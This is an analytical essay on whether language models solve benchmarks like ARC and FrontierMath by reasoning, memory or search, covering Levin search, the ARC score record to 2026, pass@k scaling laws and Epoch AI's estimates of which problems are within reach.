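Theorists have a reference point for searches of this kind. In 1973 Levin published an algorithm that solves any problem whose answers a computer can check. As Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the result, its running time is at most

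2^l · t,

where l is the length in bits of the fastest program that solves the problem, and t is that program's running time plus the time to verify its answer. The algorithm runs all possible programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. A 33-bit program that needs one millisecond gets it after about 100 days. An 11-bit program that needs one millisecond gets it after two seconds.

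In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) connect this to language models. By a standard result in information theory, something with probability p can be encoded in log2(1/p) bits. If a model gives the solution a probability of 1 in 2,000, the solution is in effect an 11-bit program. Each bit that training removes from this code halves the search time, as in the worked example.

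Levin search still requires choosing a blind sampler. Like Chollet's H, the length l depends on the programming language, so the choice of language determines which programs a blind search tries first.

Achille and Soatto also help with a gap in the simple count, which measures how often samples succeed but not how long they run. They consider finding an n-bit input to a function that can be inverted only by trial and error. One machine tries all 2^n inputs. Another guesses the first k bits at random and tries every ending, so its successful runs take only 2^(n−k) steps but occur with probability 2^−k. Dividing the length of a successful run by its probability gives 2^n for both machines, which shows that they do the same brute-force search.

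A chain of thought can hide search in the same way. Suppose a model writes out 2,000 candidates in one long answer, tests each and reports the one that works. Its first sample succeeds, so p is close to 1 and it gets all 33 bits under the simple count. But it has tried as many candidates as a model that needs 2,000 short samples. To compare models whose answers differ greatly in length, one should therefore divide answer length by success rate before taking the logarithm.

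### Good guesses and memorised patterns

A large saving shows that the model guesses well, but it could do so because it has memorised the right patterns. A model that has memorised the whole solution gives it on the first try and saves all 33 bits without any reasoning.

The theory supports this objection. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the speed-up from training equals the information the solution shares with the training data. They even count memorisation as an advantage, because a fact that was useless in training may help with a later task. They worry instead about "savants", systems with so much computing power that they solve everything by brute force and learn nothing transferable. They therefore propose to measure intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or compute, which penalises brute force but gives very high scores to a system that recalls the answer.

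DreamCoder supports the objection too. The new operations let it solve six more puzzles, but it still searched by plain enumeration. The saving came from reusing pieces of earlier solutions, and I doubt many people would call that reasoning about the new puzzle.

Some of the saved bits may also come from whoever wrote the prompt. Achille and Soatto calculate that a useful hint of ten bits, only a few tokens, shortens the search by a factor of about 1,000. Simply counting the saved bits would therefore credit GPT-4o with some of the work Greenblatt put into his prompts.

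A researcher can separate some of these contributions by giving the model the same prompt without the puzzle's grids and calling its success rate p0. Then log2(p0/q) is what the model and the prompt supply on any puzzle, and log2(p/p0) is what the model gained from seeing this one. If p0 were one in a million, the 22 bits in the example would split into 13 from general habits and the prompt, and 9 from the grids. Estimating p0 doesn't require millions of samples. A researcher can take a known correct program and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens under the prompt without grids. The result is a lower bound, because other correct programs add to the total.

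The nine bits from the grids are better evidence of reasoning than the other thirteen, but they could still come from memory if the model saw the puzzle in training and the grids only prompt it to recall the solution. The same doubt arises in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), which uses GPT-4 to write starting programs for a search. On a task called DoorKey, GPT-4's program had the right two-stage structure but navigated badly, and the search then repaired the navigation. It is hard to tell whether GPT-4 worked out the two stages from the task or already knew many two-stage programs.

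Memory and reasoning are hard to tell apart when a model recalls only familiar patterns and not whole solutions. Achille and Soatto give the example of a sequence of proof steps that recurs so often that people make it a named theorem, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and then think to try it more often. This is memorising a pattern, but it is also how mathematicians reason. Chollet and colleagues describe a spectrum with program search at one end, which combines a few generic operations in deep chains. At the other end is fine-tuning a language model on a puzzle's own examples, which makes shallow combinations of a vast number of specialised pieces. A system at either end of this spectrum could save 22 bits.

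Measuring how the saving changes with the length of the solution would be more informative. In the 100-operation DSL, each extra step adds 6.6 bits to a blind search. If a model mostly recalls stored combinations, its remaining bits should rise by nearly that much for each step beyond those combinations, and more slowly if it works out the steps from the grids. A slower rise would not be conclusive, because a model that has only learned which operations tend to follow one another would also save some bits on each step.

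## The record on the ARC puzzles, 2020 to 2026

Programmers have tried blind search on the ARC puzzles since 2020, and language models were later tested on the same kinds of hidden test sets, so we can compare the scores of the two approaches. In 2024, GPT-4o needed thousands of samples per puzzle to solve fewer than half of the original puzzles, but by 2026, new models solved nearly all of them in ordinary runs.

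### The puzzles and their demonstration pairs

Each puzzle begins with a few demonstration pairs, typically two to five. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's hidden rule makes from it. One simple rule is that objects fall. The solver then gets a test input and must produce the matching output with every cell correct. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and each cell is one of ten colours. The designers tried to give every puzzle its own rule and to use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who attempted the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

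The original collection has 800 public puzzles, half for training and half for evaluation. Competition entries are scored on a private set of 100. Since 2024, commercial models have been tested on a separate "semi-private" set of 100, which could leak because these models run on their makers' servers.

The demonstration pairs work as a filter because a computer can run a candidate program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the outputs shown. Every solver sees these pairs, so using them adds no outside information. The system must then choose two answers, and the organisers use the answer key only to mark them. A generate-and-filter score on ARC therefore depends on which answers the system selects. It can be lower than coverage on the same samples, because the system sometimes rejects a correct program in favour of wrong ones that also fit the pairs.

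This filter works only on candidates that a computer can run. If a model writes an answer grid directly, there is nothing to compare it with. Lucky guesses are less of a worry than in multiple-choice tests, since even a 3-by-3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways.

### Blind search over hand-made operations

The first ARC competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and drew 913 teams. A contestant known as icecuber won by solving about 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning entry used brute-force search over a library of hand-made operations, and this remained the dominant approach to ARC for the next three years.

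In its basic form, such a search applies every operation in the library, for example mirroring, cropping or recolouring, to the demonstration inputs. It then applies every operation to each of the resulting grids, and so on. It keeps any chain of operations that turns all the demonstration inputs into the right outputs, and runs that chain on the test input. If two chains produce identical grids from every input, the search can drop one, because any further operation would also give identical results. Even so, the number of chains soon becomes unmanageable as they get longer.

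The original puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search because their solutions were short. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that most of them require only one or two steps of reasoning. A step may take several operations in a domain-specific language (DSL), but many solutions were evidently short enough to find by trying every combination of operations.

In 2020, 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one team, mostly with variants of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the set might be vulnerable to exhaustive search. ARC Prize makes the stronger claim that brute force with no AI can solve at least 50% of ARC. But no single program scored 49%. Getting that score from the combined entries would require an answer key to pick out which team was right on each puzzle. The figure is a form of coverage, counted across teams instead of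 samples.

The fairer comparison for a language model is with the best single entry that relied on blind search, which reached 40% according to ARC Prize's report on the 2024 competition. Even that figure may be a little high, because the organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in every competition from 2020 to 2024 and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. Contestants could learn a little from each score about which changes to their programs helped on those particular puzzles.

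### The GPT-4o entry

Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and revise some of them, and used the demonstration pairs to filter the programs. ARC Prize reports 2,048 programs per puzzle, while Greenblatt reports around 8,000. The entry solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles and 43% of the semi-private ones. In ARC Prize's baseline test, GPT-4o solved 9% and 5%, respectively, with one direct attempt.

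Sampling accounts for only part of the difference, because the baseline test used a plain prompt, whereas Greenblatt had put a lot of work into his prompts and added the revision step. His curve isolates the effect of sampling better, because only the number of programs changes along it. Accuracy, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of three submissions is right, rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of programs doubles.

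ARC Prize's report on the 2024 competition concluded that program search guided by a language model had not decisively beaten blind search with a DSL. The scores support this conclusion, since GPT-4o's 43% is only three points above the best blind search, and chance alone can easily move a score on 100 puzzles by five points. The two scores also come from different sets of puzzles.

GPT-4o had to find its solutions among the far larger number of programs that Python allows, so the tie on score doesn't mean it was searching blindly. But each of its tries also took far more computation. The tie therefore gives the latent-reasoning reading some support if we compare the number of tries, but none if we compare the computation used.

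Other methods reached similar scores with neither a language model nor a search through candidate programs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains on just the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves 20% of the original evaluation puzzles, about the same share as icecuber. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, reaches 45% by repeatedly correcting its own answer. A score in the forties on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a system solved them in any particular way.

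ARC Prize estimates that a score of 85% would take 100 million programs per puzzle, about 49,000 times the 2,048 it reports for Greenblatt's entry. If the estimate extends his curve, it implies that the score would keep rising by just under three points each time the number of programs doubled, for almost 16 more doublings. Nobody has tested this. The curve must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%, and it may flatten early if GPT-4o has practically no chance of solving some puzzles. The estimate also assumes that the model stays the same, but the next record came from a different model using far fewer programs.

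### Berman's evolutionary search

Jeremy Berman raised the record from 43% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and at most 500 programs per puzzle. As he explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, his method borrows from biological evolution. The model first writes up to 250 programs. A scorer ranks them by how many demonstration outputs they reproduce exactly, then by how many individual cells they get right. The best programs go back to the model with their errors, and it revises them. This repeats until a program fits all the demonstration pairs, for at most four generations.

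Ranking in this way can discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solve the first two demonstration pairs and another solves only the third, keeping the best ten loses the only program that solved the third pair. Berman therefore also used prompts that combine several programs, including at least one that solves each pair, if any program does.

Berman tested whether revision helps, using 60 of the public training puzzles and 200 calls to the model for each. The model solved 42 puzzles with 200 independent programs and 45 with four generations of 50 programs. Of those 45 solutions, 19 came from the later generations. Berman concludes that revising works better than sampling everything at once.

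In Berman's test, showing the model its mistakes may have helped little more than letting it try again from scratch. In the four-generation run, the first 50 programs solved 26 puzzles, and the 150 revised programs that followed solved 19 more. If the first 50 programs in the other run, all written from scratch, also solved about 26, then the remaining 150 solved about 16 more. A difference of three puzzles out of 60 could be chance. This gives some support to the search reading, though the puzzles were fairly easy and Berman had the budget for only one experiment of this size.

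He also found that many failed programs were wrong in only one or two cells. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had nearly understood the rule, because in many ARC puzzles the output differs from the input in just a few cells, so a program that copies the input with few changes would also come close.

Berman started from something like the latent-reasoning reading. He wondered whether models already had the intelligence to solve ARC and would give the right answer if prodded enough. After reading the model's responses, most of which he says contained plainly false statements, he described what it does as "highly educated guessing". He still thinks that generating many guesses and searching through them intelligently might replace deduction if the guesses can be verified. ARC's demonstration pairs make that possible, but he doubts that most other problems offer a way to check guesses.

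### o3 and its 1,024 samples

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. According to ARC Prize, the larger run used 172 times as much compute. By its token counts, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra compute went into taking more samples rather than longer ones.

o3 therefore reached most of its score with six samples. The other 1,018 added about 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling of the sample count. Repeated sampling can explain those 12 points, but six samples are far too few to explain the 75.7%. If search produced that score, it must have happened within the individual samples, which were long enough to contain a lot of search.

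If o3's candidates were chains of thought in ordinary language, as Chollet supposed, a computer could not test them by running them on the demonstration pairs, as it could with Greenblatt's and Berman's code. Chollet pointed out that another model would have to judge them and might judge badly on unfamiliar puzzles.

The preview's costs are uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for it. ARC Prize originally reported $6,677 for the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. It later used the price of another OpenAI model to estimate costs of $26 per semi-private puzzle with six samples and $4,560 with 1,024. In the ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues estimate $200 and $20,000 for the same two settings. For comparison, ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

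OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training contributed to the score. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting. Since it differed in more than one way and ran with different amounts of compute, its lower score doesn't measure the effect of the training puzzles either.

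### The attempt to remove brute-force puzzles

ARC Prize released a second version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Chollet and colleagues wanted to leave out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, because they say such puzzles carry no information about progress towards general intelligence. The new puzzles combine several rules or require many dependent steps. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In others, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, or a colour determines which of two rules applies.

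At least two human testers solved each puzzle in the new evaluation sets, and successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes. Icecuber's program scored 17.0% on the original semi-private puzzles and 1.6% on the new ones. The released o3's score fell further in relative terms, from 53.0% to 3.0%. The ARChitects, who had won the 2024 competition by training a model further on each puzzle's demonstration pairs, went from 56.0% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise, so the new puzzles didn't show which of these methods was better.

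Puzzles chosen to defeat search also defeated o3, which could mean either that o3 had been searching all along or that its reasoning was unreliable. A solver that gets each step right 73% of the time will solve 53% of two-step puzzles and only 3% of eleven-step ones. Longer solutions are harder for both a blind search and a careless reasoner, so a fall in the score cannot distinguish between the two.

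### Scores and costs up to 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were low at first but rose within a few months. By December 2025, the best verified commercial model was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. The company Poetiq then wrote a program that repeatedly calls Gemini 3 Pro, checks its attempts and prompts it to improve them. This raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle, Chollet and colleagues report. Poetiq gained 23 points at 38 times the cost, a trade much like Greenblatt's with GPT-4o.

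Newer models soon made that unnecessary. In ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original puzzles at $0.52 per puzzle. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported that the model scored 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, puts OpenAI's model above 90% on both, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

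The table gives results on the semi-private sets. A dash means that no comparable score is available.

| System | Method | Original puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020) | Blind search with a DSL | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One direct attempt | 5% | – |
| GPT-4o, Greenblatt (2024) | Thousands of programs, filtered | 43% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Berman (2024) | Up to 500 programs, revised and filtered | 53.6% | – |
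| o3 preview (2024) | 6 samples | 75.7% | – |
| o3 preview (2024) | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | – |
| Released o3 (2025) | Medium reasoning setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Maximum reasoning setting | 97.5% | 90.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ten points higher than o3's largest run, which cost nearly 9,000 times as much by ARC Prize's figure. Prices per token change for commercial reasons, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much less computation Gemini used.

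### From thousands of samples to one run

If the latent-reasoning reading is right, later training should turn rare successes into regular ones, and this seems at first to have happened on ARC. GPT-4o found some solutions only after thousands of tries, and two years later other models found them routinely. It might seem that sceptics were wrong to dismiss the early successes as products of search.

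But Gemini 3.1 Pro did much more than reliably solve the puzzles that GPT-4o had solved with sampling. GPT-4o's entry solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98%, so at least 55 percentage points of the newer model's score came from puzzles on which thousands of GPT-4o's programs had failed. GPT-4o might have solved some of these with many more tries.

They are also different models from different companies, trained on different data. The ARC record doesn't include a test of one model on the same puzzles before and after training, which a researcher would need to show that training turns rare successes into regular ones.

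**Training on ARC-like puzzles.** Chollet and colleagues think developers' training data now covers ARC well, whether or not anyone intended it. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, puzzles written as numbers, with no mention of ARC or its colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

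*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few in the hidden set would be unfamiliar to the model. If developers did this, they moved generate-and-filter from the test into training, where its cost isn't included in the price per puzzle.

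A model that knows the colour code has not necessarily practised on millions of other puzzles, since it could have learned the code from the public ones, which have been online since 2019. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much familiarity with ARC raised the scores. Practice is also different from memorising answers, because the semi-private puzzles have their own rules. But such practice makes a high score in 2026 weaker evidence of how the model would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

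Models that answer directly, without long written reasoning, provide a partial check on the training explanation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest of them still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. If the hidden puzzles had simply become familiar patterns, one might expect these models to complete them at once. The training explanation could still hold if the familiar patterns are steps of reasoning, which a model has to write out to use. ARC Prize made this argument about o1 in 2024, describing the change as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning.

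Training on old puzzles and trial and error both help less on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive games with no instructions and counts every move against the player. Its designers checked that random play could not beat any level after the introductory one within a million moves. Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model with ARC Prize's standard software. With software that preserves its earlier reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9%.

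Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline to carry out its solutions, so it cannot have been trying moves at random until something worked. This is the best evidence in the ARC record that a recent model can work out unfamiliar rules from limited experience. Doubts remain because developers had months to train on games like the public examples, and because the score does not count any computation between moves.

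A model that seems to solve a puzzle in one run may have tried and rejected many rules before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, took 70 hours on the 400 public puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for the earlier GPT-4o. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 rejects its solution for breaking one of the puzzle's requirements and starts looking for another arrangement. They see long reasoning as repeated exploration and checking, much like the loops that Berman and Poetiq built around their models.

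The price limits how much of this can happen. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, $0.52 pays for at most 52,000 tokens. That is enough for about 260 programs of 200 tokens each, far fewer than even the 2,048 that ARC Prize reports for GPT-4o. But if the model describes each idea in only 20 tokens, 2,600 ideas would fit, so the price alone doesn't rule out a search through thousands of candidates. Checking ideas against the grids also takes tokens, so the real number would be smaller.

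The limit on search is much tighter for one of the original puzzles, which Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, enough to state perhaps five ideas and check hardly any. Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle, so a long chain of thought doesn't show that a puzzle required a long search. However, Gemini 3 Pro may have recalled the solution if it had seen the puzzle in training.

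## Experiments on how success grows with the number of samples

Greenblatt's ARC score rose by roughly the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found similar curves on five other tasks. Two later explanations of such curves use their data.

Two of the five tasks were sets of maths word problems, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH. MiniF2F-MATH required formal proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, and CodeContests required solutions to competitive programming problems. On these four, the researchers drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3, Meta's open model. The fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real GitHub issues, which a model fixes by editing the project's code until its tests pass. This needed a longer context than Llama-3 allowed, so they made 250 attempts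 per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. Each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing files.

Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. GPT-4o beat the two Llama models and the DeepSeek model on every task when each had one attempt, but all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough samples. The smaller Llama's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, though majority voting and reward models recover little of this gain without an answer key. The relative increase was largest for weak models. Gemma-2B, for example, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests.

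Unreliable tests could have inflated the SWE-bench result. For 11.3% of the issues, the same fix can pass the tests on one run and fail on the next, so more attempts give more chances of a lucky pass. Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without those issues and got similar results.

### The fitted curve

If c is coverage and k is the number of samples, Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly follow

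c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both are negative, so k^b shrinks towards zero as k grows and c approaches 1. The researchers call this an exponentiated power law.

On SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the first and last points has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 26.9% coverage with five attempts, but the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%. On average, coverage rose by about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled.

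The fit was worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the smaller Llama's curve clearly departs from the formula. A good fit is also not strong evidence about what produced the curve, because a formula with two adjustable constants can follow many smooth rising curves fairly closely.

Brown and colleagues also compared models from the same family on the same task. The models' coverage curves looked S-shaped when plotted against the number of samples on a logarithmic axis, with the same slope but different horizontal positions. If a small model needs ten times as many samples as a large one to reach 20% coverage, it also needs about ten times as many to reach 40%.

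### Why the average falls so slowly

On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Coverage of a whole benchmark, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, improves much more slowly because success rates vary widely between problems.

Suppose the success rates p on a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k samples is then the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1), so 1% remain after 99 samples. Most of these have a success rate below about 1/k, because the model has almost certainly solved the easier ones. The number of very hard problems therefore determines how coverage rises at large k.

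The Beta distribution covers many other spreads. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives a success rate p the density

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α puts many problems near zero. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this density multiplies in k more factors of (1 − p), so β becomes β + k and the unsolved share is

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α) for large k.

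Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The fraction containing Γ doesn't depend on k, so each doubling of k multiplies the unsolved share by 2^(−α). Coverage is 1 minus the unsolved share, and when that share is small, the logarithm of coverage is almost exactly the share's negative. At large k, this gives the fitted law of Brown and colleagues, with b equal to −α.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived this result and fitted it to the Large Language Monkeys data. He works with failure rates, so his two parameters are swapped. In the notation used here, the fits gave an α of about 0.35 and a β between 2 and 20. With α = 0.35 and β = 5, the average success rate is 6.5%, and coverage is 33% with 10 samples, 66% with 100, 85% with 1,000 and 93% with 10,000. The middle of this curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. If every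 problem had a success rate of 6.5%, coverage would reach 99.9% with 100 samples.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested the explanation on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models. The failure rate fell exponentially with the number of samples, k, on each problem, while the average failure rate followed a power law. They also proved that the power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. The average failure rate follows k^(−α) at large k if the density of per-problem success rates, p, behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

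If every problem has at least some minimum success rate above zero, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power law. But the share of problems solved, plotted against log k, can still look like a straight line over a wide range. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 1 in 10,000. With each doubling of k, roughly another 7.5% of the benchmark's problems are solved, until k nears 10,000.

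Levi offers a second explanation, in which each try is less independent than the last. For example, if the i-th try counts as 1/i of an independent one, 1,000 tries count as about 7.5. This version also fits the data well, but he treats it only as an effective description. Varied problem difficulty is the better explanation, because Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently and Schaeffer and colleagues observed the exponential fall on individual problems.

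### Reasoning, memory and blind search with the same curve

A blind search can also produce a steady rise. With the 100-operation DSL from the earlier example, each extra operation a puzzle needs multiplies the expected number of random tries by 100. If a fifth of the puzzles need one operation, a fifth need two, and so on up to five, coverage rises by a fifth of the set with every hundredfold increase in samples, or about three percentage points per doubling on average. The curve would have visible steps if every puzzle had only one correct program, but the steps would smooth out if the number of correct programs varied between puzzles.

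A model that reasons carelessly gives the same kind of curve. Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, analysed eleven independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic geometry that takes seven conceptual steps and has a large integer as its answer. Only one attempt got the right integer, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. If every step had the same independent chance of success, one correct answer in eleven would correspond to about 71% per step. (One success is far too few for a reliable estimate.)

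For such a model, each extra step multiplies the expected number of tries by 1.4 instead of 100, so about 13 extra steps increase its tries by the same factor as one extra operation does for the blind search. But the expected number of tries grows exponentially with solution length for both, so the careless reasoner on problems with widely varying lengths and the blind search on problems with one to five operations can have identical curves. The slope can't distinguish the two unless we know how long the solutions are.

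Memory can also produce the curve. Levi's model assumes that the system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. He tested the idea with a small network trained to reproduce pictures of clothing, a task that requires no reasoning, and counted a try as a success if the output was close enough to the original. The network's pass@k curves matched his predictions.

### The horizontal offset

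A curve's horizontal position shows how much search the model saves. If one sampler's success rate is ten times another's on every hard problem, it reaches the same coverage with about a tenth of the samples. Its curve has the same shape but lies 3.3 doublings further left, saving 3.3 bits in the earlier count. To compare a model with blind search, a researcher would have to run both on the same problems. Brown and colleagues compared only language models, so the offsets between their curves show how much better one model guesses than another.

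The parallel curves count somewhat against the idea of a careless reasoner. If larger models made fewer mistakes per step, their advantage should grow with the length of the problem, and their curves should be steeper. A constant offset suggests that a larger model's chance of success is higher by about the same factor on hard and moderately hard problems. However, Brown and colleagues judged how well the curves matched by shifting them until they overlapped, and curves for a whole benchmark don't show whether two models solve the same problems.

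The offset also depends on whether one counts samples or computation. With the same total computation, the smaller Llama covered more of GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH than the larger one, because it could generate more samples. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice. Across the whole benchmark, five DeepSeek attempts per SWE-bench issue cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of the issues, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue cost $39 and solved 24%.

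### Problems that no sample solves

Extra samples don't always raise coverage. On CodeContests, none of the Pythia models wrote a correct program, not even those much larger than Gemma-2B. A filter can only pick out a correct program if the model writes one. Yet Pythia-160M, one of the smallest Pythia models, reached 57% coverage on MATH, though guessing may account for some of its successes.

A model can also score zero on a problem because the checker is faulty. The larger Llama failed one GSM8K problem in all 10,000 samples, and the answer key for that problem turned out to be wrong. Brown and colleagues also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. Some of these problems have several valid outputs but the tests accept only one, so a model must solve the problem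 and also happen to produce that output.

Even with a sound checker, no finite number of failures shows that the success rate is exactly zero. A problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, needs about 709 samples for an even chance of at least one success. This example comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which tried to estimate how many of the benchmark's problems the models of the time could solve at all.

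### Epoch AI's estimate for FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a guess is unlikely to be right. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 32 times on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

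| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

These curves flatten earlier than those of Brown and colleagues. The first doubling of the number of samples added 5.4 points to GPT-5's score and the fifth added 1.5, and the gain shrank by about a point with each doubling. Epoch AI extrapolated this trend and concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%.

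The flattening is stronger than a simple power law would produce. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of samples solves the same fraction of the remaining problems. GPT-5 solved about 8% of the remaining problems with the first doubling but only 2.5% with the last. One explanation is that a large group of problems had success rates at or very near zero. Levi's model allows for such a group by multiplying coverage by a ceiling below 1.

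The estimated ceiling depends on how one extends the curve. If each further doubling solved 2.5% of the remaining problems, GPT-5 would reach about 58% after ten more doublings, or roughly 33,000 runs. Epoch AI's extrapolation stops at about 47%, though Epoch AI acknowledges that growth could continue very slowly without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting such curves by fitting a distribution to the success rates, including those too low to measure individually. In tests on synthetic data, this cut the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten compared with fitting the curve directly. But any such forecast relies on an assumption about problems that no run has yet solved.

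Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems chosen at random from the 125 that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. This rules out the possibility that most of the unsolved problems needed only another hundred tries, but ten problems are too few to rule out a smaller share. If 30 problems, a tenth of the benchmark, were solvable this way, a random sample of ten from the 125 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

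Adding runs from other models solved fewer new problems than one might expect. Across 127 runs of many systems, 57% of the problems were solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI attributes the difference to web search, since some problems require adapting an obscure result from the literature. Which problems a model can solve therefore depends on its tools as well as the number of tries.

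Epoch AI estimated an overall ceiling of 70%. It started from 57%, added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and guessed another 6 for all the other systems. It allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was likely out of reach for the models of October 2025.

### The corrected problems and the 2026 scores

The allowance for faulty problems was much too small. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared in June. It changed 123 of the 300 problems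 in Tiers 1-3 and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If the answer key is wrong for a problem, a model gets zero successes on it however well it reasons and however many samples it draws. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a milder case, a public problem with a mistake in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one. Errors in the answer key therefore explain part of the 2025 ceiling. It is unclear how much they explain, because a model may also have given the expected answer to a faulty problem.

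The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. This is well above Epoch AI's estimated 2025 ceiling of 70%, but doesn't refute that estimate, which concerned older models. Testing it would require rerunning GPT-5 many times on the corrected problems.

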